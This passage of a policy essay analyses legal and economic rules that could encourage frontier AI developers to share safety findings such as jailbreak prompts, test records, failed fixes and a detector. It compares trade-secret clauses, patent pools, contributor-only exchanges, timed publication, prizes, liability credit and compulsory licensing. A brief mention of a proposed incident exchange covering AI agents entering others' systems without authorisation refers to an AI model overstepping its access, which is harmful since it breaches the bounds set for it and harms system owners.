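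In 2019 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Nearly all of these hospitals found it valuable, and 80% said its feedback had helped prevent later harm. Other hospitals often thought membership would duplicate work they already did, and some were unsure how far the legal protection went.

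These are the opinions of hospitals that chose to use the service, and they don't measure its effect on patients. In separate studies, the inspector general found that 27% of hospitalized Medicare patients suffered some harm in October 2008, and 25% in October 2018. The studies used different methods, so even this small fall is uncertain. The privilege took full effect in 2009 but evidently did not transform patient safety over the next decade.

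One reason may be that staff do not report most mistakes. In 2012 the inspector general found that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only 14% of cases of harm to Medicare patients. The privilege makes a written report safer to share, but it does little to get a report from a nurse who has no time to write one or does not recognise a mistake.

### How AI differs

The Frontier Model Forum says AI developers can learn from aviation and nuclear power. The evidence that confidential safety schemes succeeded is better in those industries than in health care, but both have features that AI lacks.

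| | Companies that could take part | Does one company's accident hurt the others? | Regulator | Is safety knowledge also a product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Almost any company | Sometimes, because attackers reuse methods | Varies by industry | Mainly for security companies |
| Aviation | Dozens of airlines | Yes, if passengers lose confidence | Strong | Rarely for airlines |
| Nuclear power | About 20 operators | Yes, financially and politically | Strong | Rarely for operators |
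| Health care | Thousands of hospitals | Very little | Mixed | Rarely for hospitals |
| Frontier AI | Six in the Forum, plus a few others | Perhaps, through regulation and public distrust | No federal licensing | Often |

The small number of AI developers makes it easier to agree on terms and notice who contributes nothing, but it also makes anonymity much less useful. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, while an unsigned report about an unreleased model could have come from only a few companies. Felstead suggests that AI developers exchange reports of near-misses, but they would have to rely more on limiting how the reports are used than on removing names.

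If a nuclear accident costs more than the responsible plant's insurance covers, federal law makes the operators of other reactors contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. Each nuclear company therefore has a direct financial reason to care about the others' mistakes. By contrast, if an AI company's model injures someone, its competitors don't have to pay, and they may even gain some of its customers.

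The FAA can ground an airline and the NRC can close a reactor, so a company that ignores private criticism risks a much harsher response. No US agency licenses frontier models, so their developers have less reason to act on such criticism. They also face less punishment from which a law could offer immunity. A pilot who reports a mistake may save her licence, but A would gain nothing comparable by reporting the prompts.

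Stronger regulation could also discourage sharing if it is badly designed. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if joining an exchange triggers legal reporting duties. Under the Kentucky decision, a document that a company must prepare for the state is also harder to treat as part of a voluntary, protected exchange. A's engineers may need to keep legally required incident reports separate from their confidential notes on possible repairs.

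AI differs most from these industries in that safety knowledge can help a developer win customers. Airlines do not sell information about their pilots' mistakes, and a nuclear power company seldom loses sales because another company's reactor has fewer shutdowns. Their schemes mainly reduce the fear of punishment, lawsuits and embarrassment. In the earlier worked example, A's largest loss was its lead over competitors, which such protections do little to preserve.

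The Cyber Threat Alliance is a closer match in this respect, because many of its members sell security products that depend on knowing about threats. It requires members to contribute a minimum amount of intelligence, so a company cannot collect what its competitors discover without sharing anything itself. This rule would suit A's prompts, since other developers can contribute prompts of their own. It would be harder to apply to the detector, because the group would have to decide how many ordinary jailbreaks are worth as much as one tool that took weeks to build.

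## Which legal rules would encourage more sharing?

In the worked example, sharing a finding cost A $10 million, half of it from losing its lead over competitors, and saved it only $3 million through fewer accidents. A new rule would therefore have to cut the cost by more than $7 million or give A something in return. Some possible rules already exist in contracts or bills, while others are only ideas.

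| Design | Main effect on A | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| Non-waiver clause between companies | Smaller loss of lead | Only an idea; the existing clause covers disclosure to government |
| Legal limits on recipients' use | Smaller loss of lead | The Forum's terms and the July antitrust bill |
| Patent pledges and pools | Less legal exposure | One developer's pledge and a nine-member patent scheme |
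| Access only for contributors | Withholding costs A the others' findings | Contracts in cybersecurity |
| Publication after a fixed period | A shorter lead, but more benefit to outsiders | Normal practice for software flaws; a draft scheme for AI incidents |
| Prizes and purchases | Payment | Rewards for outside researchers, and research grants |
| Credit in regulation or liability | Lower penalties or damages | Similar rules in other fields; proposals for AI |
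| Compulsory sharing with payment | Payment, but no choice | Pesticide law; only an idea for AI |

### A non-waiver clause between companies

Once every leading competitor has A's detector, A cannot be sure that it is still a trade secret. The non-waiver clause in the 2015 cyber act covers only disclosure to the federal government, and the U.S. Senate bill of July 2026 has no such clause. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) wants "clearer frameworks and protections" for sharing, which could include a non-waiver clause.

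A clause stating only that sharing "does not waive" protection would achieve little, because B would not need to argue that A had waived anything. B would argue that the principal persons in the industry now know about the detector, so it is generally known and gives A no advantage. The clause should therefore deal with both points directly. It could read:

> If a developer shares information for a safety purpose under a written duty of confidence, a court shall disregard what the recipients learned from it when deciding whether the information is generally known and whether it has independent economic value.

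A competitor that had found the flaw independently would still count as knowing it, so the clause would preserve an existing secret but not create a new one. The clause would have to cover both state and federal claims, since A can sue under either.

The clause also needs a time limit, perhaps two or three years, after which ordinary trade secret law would apply again. If the finding leaks to the public, the clause should not restore its secrecy. But if a recipient starts selling the detector after the leak, the clause could require the recipient to prove that it worked from the public version, not A's file.

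The clause would help most with the detector and the failed fixes. A failed fix may be useful only to the few companies A has told, so under present law A could easily lose protection for it. The clause would help less with the prompts and the test records, which may have too little commercial value to qualify for protection.

A signed agreement already largely stops B from selling the detector, so the clause would mainly help A against outsiders such as company C. Suppose the agreement reduces A's loss from giving up its lead by $3 million, and the clause reduces it by another $1 million. A's cost falls to $6 million, which is still twice what it gains. The clause therefore would not give A's managers a reason to share, though it would remove one of its lawyers' reasons to object.

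### Legal limits on what recipients may do

The July bill's conditions on recipients protect A only weakly. If B sells A's detector to banks, B loses its antitrust exemption, but the sale may not violate antitrust law anyway. The bill also gives A no right to sue over the sale.

A stronger law would let A sue any recipient that used a shared finding outside the permitted purposes, whether or not the finding was a trade secret. It would be most useful for the test records. For example, B could not tell customers that A's model had failed 40% of its tests, even if a court thought that figure had no independent economic value.

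Such a law could also help in an emergency. A could send xAI a short notice that leaves out the prompts, and if xAI chose to open the full file, the statutory limits would apply without the companies having to negotiate a contract. xAI would need a real chance to refuse, since otherwise a company could impose duties on its competitors by sending them unwanted files.

The danger is that recipients would become more afraid to read warnings. Congress could reduce that fear by exempting from liability everything a recipient does to protect its own models. It could also leave information about failed fixes to be protected by contract, because it is hard to prove why an engineer did not try something.

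### Patent pledges and pools

B might also worry that A will later patent the detector and sue. A patent pledge is a public promise not to do this. In 2024 OpenAI promised to use its patents only defensively, provided the other party did not bring claims or engage in harmful activities. Crouch (2024) thought the pledge was ambiguous and might be more of a publicity move than a real commitment. A competitor could not easily tell, for instance, which activities OpenAI would consider harmful.

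Members of a shared licensing scheme make binding promises to each other. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the drug company Genentech founded the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL) in April 2026. Scherer (2026) reports in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* that SAIL's nine members hold more than 33,000 patents on foundational AI. Each may use the others' patents for foundation models and the software that supports them, but not for hardware or consumer applications. Instead of royalties, members pay $25,000 a year, with discounts for smaller companies.

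The members contribute very unequally. IBM holds about 60% of the patents likely to qualify, Microsoft 32% and Anthropic 0.3%. IBM may not mind, because each member joins mainly to avoid lawsuits. But when Scherer wrote, the scheme included only half of the Forum's members, and Amazon, Google and OpenAI were not among them. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Scherer that several leading companies regard their proprietary tools as a distinctive advantage. That view would make them reluctant to share a detector.

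SAIL is a patent scheme, so it would do little for A's findings. CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) notes that members must deal with other intellectual property, such as copyright, separately. Only the detector might be patentable, and to patent it A would have to publish how it works. At best, SAIL would remove part of A's $2 million legal exposure.

A would reassure its competitors more by promising not to sue over any use of a shared finding to protect their own models, because that promise could cover all four items.

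### Access only for contributors

In the worked example, company A saves $7 million by withholding its finding but can lose $30 million if the others then exclude it. An exclusion rule changes A's calculation more than any other design. Companies can agree to such a rule by contract, without a new statute, as the members of the Cyber Threat Alliance have.

The essay *A Viral License for AI Safety* suggests using a software licence instead, based on the GPL, which lets people change and distribute a program if they release their version on the same terms. A developer that built a model on the licensed safety code would have to accept conditions such as an outside audit. Similarly, A could release the detector's code to anyone who agreed to share improvements. But a copyright licence would not stop B from writing its own detector on the same principle, and it would not cover the failed fixes.

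Deciding what counts as a contribution is harder, since a monthly quota would lead members to submit many trivial jailbreaks. The group could count only findings that at least one other member had used, and give extra credit for tools and well-documented failures. Urgent warnings, such as the prompts, should still go to every affected developer.

Admission rules also matter for antitrust law, because the July bill's protection for exchanges does not cover boycotts. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* advises companies to adopt safeguards on participation. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and some smaller companies share the FTC chairman's concern that a waiver could strengthen the largest developers. As Just Security points out, the July bill would protect small developers that share, but it would not get them into the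 Forum.

Under a fair rule, the group would admit any developer that can keep the files secure, accepts the terms and contributes in proportion to its size. A company with two safety engineers, for example, could contribute by running the group's tests on its own model and reporting the results. If the group refuses an applicant, it should give reasons and allow an appeal to someone who does not work for a member.

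Foreign companies are a harder case. Linda Biel of Jamster Capital, the company hired to manage SAIL, said SAIL had not ruled out Chinese members but did not want to admit companies with a history of disregarding intellectual property. A safety group could also judge applicants by their conduct, though US export controls might limit what it could send to foreign members.

### Publication after a fixed period

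People who find software flaws often tell the developer in confidence and publish the details later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the developer 90 days to release a fix before it publishes. If the developer releases one by then, the team usually waits 30 days after the release so that users can install it. The deadline pushes developers who would otherwise delay, and publication lets other people learn from the mistake.

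A similar timetable has been drafted for AI. On 4 August 2026, Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The draft came from members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations that includes Nvidia and Cisco. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out the proposed deadlines:

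- members notify affected organisations as soon as possible;
- they send SAFE a confidential report within four business days;
- they publish a preliminary account within 30 days, when appropriate;
- they report on repairs within 90 days.

SAFE would cover incidents such as an AI system entering someone else's system without authorisation, and certain near misses. A found its prompts in its own tests, so it might not have to report them. SAFE also offers no formal protection from lawsuits. An Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but companies that like a draft may still hesitate to report their first embarrassing incident.

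For A's findings, a single deadline would be a mistake. If competitors would probably discover the prompts in six weeks anyway, a promise to publish something about the flaw after 90 days costs A almost nothing. The same deadline for the detector would destroy most of A's lead, and A might then not share it. A workable timetable could be:

| Item | What A publishes, and when |
|---|---|
| The flaw | A general description after 90 days, but not the working prompts |
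| The test records | Summary results after 90 days |
| The failed fixes | A full account after two years |
| The detector | The basic design after two years |

AI models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. A software company can usually correct a faulty line of code, but an AI developer may find no complete defence against a family of prompts, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. An independent reviewer should therefore be able to postpone publication when it would help attackers more than defenders.

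### Paying for findings

If A loses $7 million by sharing, a payment of $8 million makes sharing worthwhile for A. The payment only moves money between the parties, so the total gain is still $43 million. The price is hard to set because a buyer cannot value a secret without seeing it.

In *Patent Buyouts* (1998), the economist Michael Kremer proposed that governments buy patents. The government would hold an auction to estimate a patent's private value, pay the owner more than that, and usually make the invention free for everyone to use. Occasionally it would sell the patent to the winning bidder instead, so that companies had a reason to bid honestly. A public fund could try this with A's detector, which bidders can test without seeing how it works, but not with the failed fixes.

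A prize can avoid the valuation problem by paying for results. The fund might pay A according to how many attacks the detector stopped on other companies' models during its first year. For failed fixes, it could pay a small fixed sum for each documented experiment that another developer had also planned to run. If it paid for every failure, it would encourage companies to run cheap experiments that they expected to fail.

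Developers already pay outsiders to report flaws. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that could defeat its safeguards on ten biological and chemical questions. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne, which runs such reward programmes, is also trying to persuade companies to promise legal protection to good-faith AI researchers. But a large developer would not give up a commercial lead for $25,000.

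Public money for some of the world's richest companies would be unpopular, and A might demand payment for warnings it would otherwise have given for free. The competitors could pay instead. If each of the five paid $1.5 million, A would receive $7.5 million and each competitor would still be $4.5 million better off. Public money would be better spent on universities, which have no product lead to lose and normally want to publish. Felstead notes that the Forum's AI Safety Fund already supports independent research. However, independent researchers usually cannot study an unreleased model without its developer's permission.

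### Credit for companies that share

Regulators could reduce penalties for companies that share. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses protection for companies that discover a violation through systematic audits, disclose it promptly and correct it, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith cases. Under a similar policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company reports a violation within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days. The agency may still recover any profit the company made from the violation.

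These rules reward companies for telling a regulator. To encourage sharing, the law would also have to require a warning to other affected developers. Hattingh describes a federal AI liability proposal that would require public disclosure in return for protection from lawsuits. Developers could redact a trade secret only if it was unrelated to safety, so A might have to reveal more about its detector than it would to a closed group.

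The credit could be worth more than the cost of sharing. If A expects $40 million in penalties and damages from other incidents, a 20% reduction is worth $8 million. But someone injured in one of those incidents might receive less compensation because A had shared an unrelated finding. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues for liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour.

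A narrower rule would avoid most of this problem. Courts could refuse to treat A's warning to competitors as an admission of fault, while still letting injured people obtain the original test records and question A's engineers. This would reduce A's legal risk from sharing the prompts and the failed fixes without hiding what A knew.

Liability could also increase A's gain from preventing accidents at other companies. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal under which, if one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the others would have to cover the rest, with riskier companies paying larger shares. Suppose the unpaid damages were $50 billion and A had to cover 15%, or $7.5 billion. If sharing the detector reduced the probability of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, A would save an expected $7.5 million. Added to the original $3 million,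 this would bring A's gain to $10.5 million, just above the $10 million cost.

This proposal would be difficult to administer because someone would have to measure how risky each company was. A developer might also take more risks if it knew that competitors would pay part of the cost. The proposal limits that danger by making the responsible company pay first, but a company already close to bankruptcy would have little to lose.

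### Compulsory sharing with payment

A law could require A to license a remedy to its competitors at a price set by an arbitrator, much as US pesticide law lets later applicants rely on earlier test data. Similarly, under the Clean Air Act, a court can order a company to license a patented invention if others need it to meet certain emission standards and have no reasonable alternative, and if the lack of a license would seriously reduce competition.

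For AI, the rule could apply when a serious flaw affects several models and only one developer has an adequate remedy. If an arbitrator set the price of A's detector at $1.5 million for each of the five competitors, A would receive $7.5 million, slightly more than the $7 million it loses. The licence would let the competitors protect their own models but not sell the detector to banks.

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* shows that Congress can manage the constitutional problem by giving notice and providing compensation. Hattingh adds that a law can make disclosure a condition of a benefit such as registration or a safe harbour. That would be harder in the US at present, because developers don't need a federal licence to release a frontier model.

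Compulsory sharing could also discourage research. If arbitrators set prices too low, A would have less reason to build the next detector and might avoid recording an unfinished one. The price should cover a share of the cost of A's failed attempts as well as the successful one. Compulsory sharing would not suit the failed fixes, since officials could hardly order A to share experiments they did not know about. A also should not be able to delay a warning about the prompts while an arbitrator considers their price.

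### How the designs work together

The secrecy rules complement contributor-only access. Suppose a contract, a non-waiver clause and limits on use together preserve $4 million of the lead A would lose by sharing, and an evidence rule removes its $2 million legal exposure. A's cost of sharing falls to $4 million, still $1 million more than its gain from fewer accidents. The prospect of receiving other companies' findings, which only contributors can see, can easily make up that difference. Without the secrecy rules, A might not trust the group enough to share first.

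But stronger secrecy can leave everyone outside the group worse informed. If a clause protected shared findings for ten years, A might tell its competitors more. Meanwhile, universities might repeat experiments that had already failed, small developers might use weaker safeguards, and the public might never learn how often models had failed.

A shorter period would preserve most of the incentive. If the commercial value of a finding halves each year, three quarters of its total value comes in the first two years and less than a thousandth after the tenth. Extending a two-year clause to ten years would therefore add much less to A's incentive than the extra length suggests, but outsiders would wait eight more years.

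Publication also weakens the penalty for not contributing, because an excluded company can wait for the findings to be published. In the worked example, a company would again gain more by withholding than by sharing if early publication gave an excluded company more than about 77% of the value of the others' findings. The group should therefore publish warnings quickly and commercially valuable tools later.

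Compulsory licences could undermine the club in a similar way. If a company could buy each of the five other findings for $1.5 million, it would pay $7.5 million but save $7 million by withholding its own, so contributing would be only $500,000 cheaper. An arbitrator should set a higher price for companies that refuse to contribute, except where their users face an urgent danger.

### Who decides what stays confidential?

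If the members decide what to publish, they will be tempted to withhold a commercial secret by describing it as a danger to the public. The SAFE proposal calls for independent governance so that no single company or part of the industry controls SAFE's findings. A sharing group could similarly appoint a reviewer who has no financial interest in any member and can read every file.

The reviewer should apply different rules to different reasons for secrecy. A could keep its detector's design secret for two years because competitors might copy it, but could not extend that period for commercial reasons. A could keep the working prompts secret for longer if people could still use them to cause serious harm, but it would have to justify the secrecy again each year. The reviewer would publish the number of these extensions and the general reasons for them.

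A government body might do this better than a private auditor chosen by the developers. The Institute for Security and Technology says that with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private system. It also warns that a safety check has little force if the agency lacks staff and developers can go ahead once a deadline passes. The review here could also have little force if findings stayed secret whenever the reviewer missed its deadline. Findings that A wants to keep secret for commercial reasons should therefore become public automatically at the deadline, but working prompts should stay confidential until the reviewer decides.
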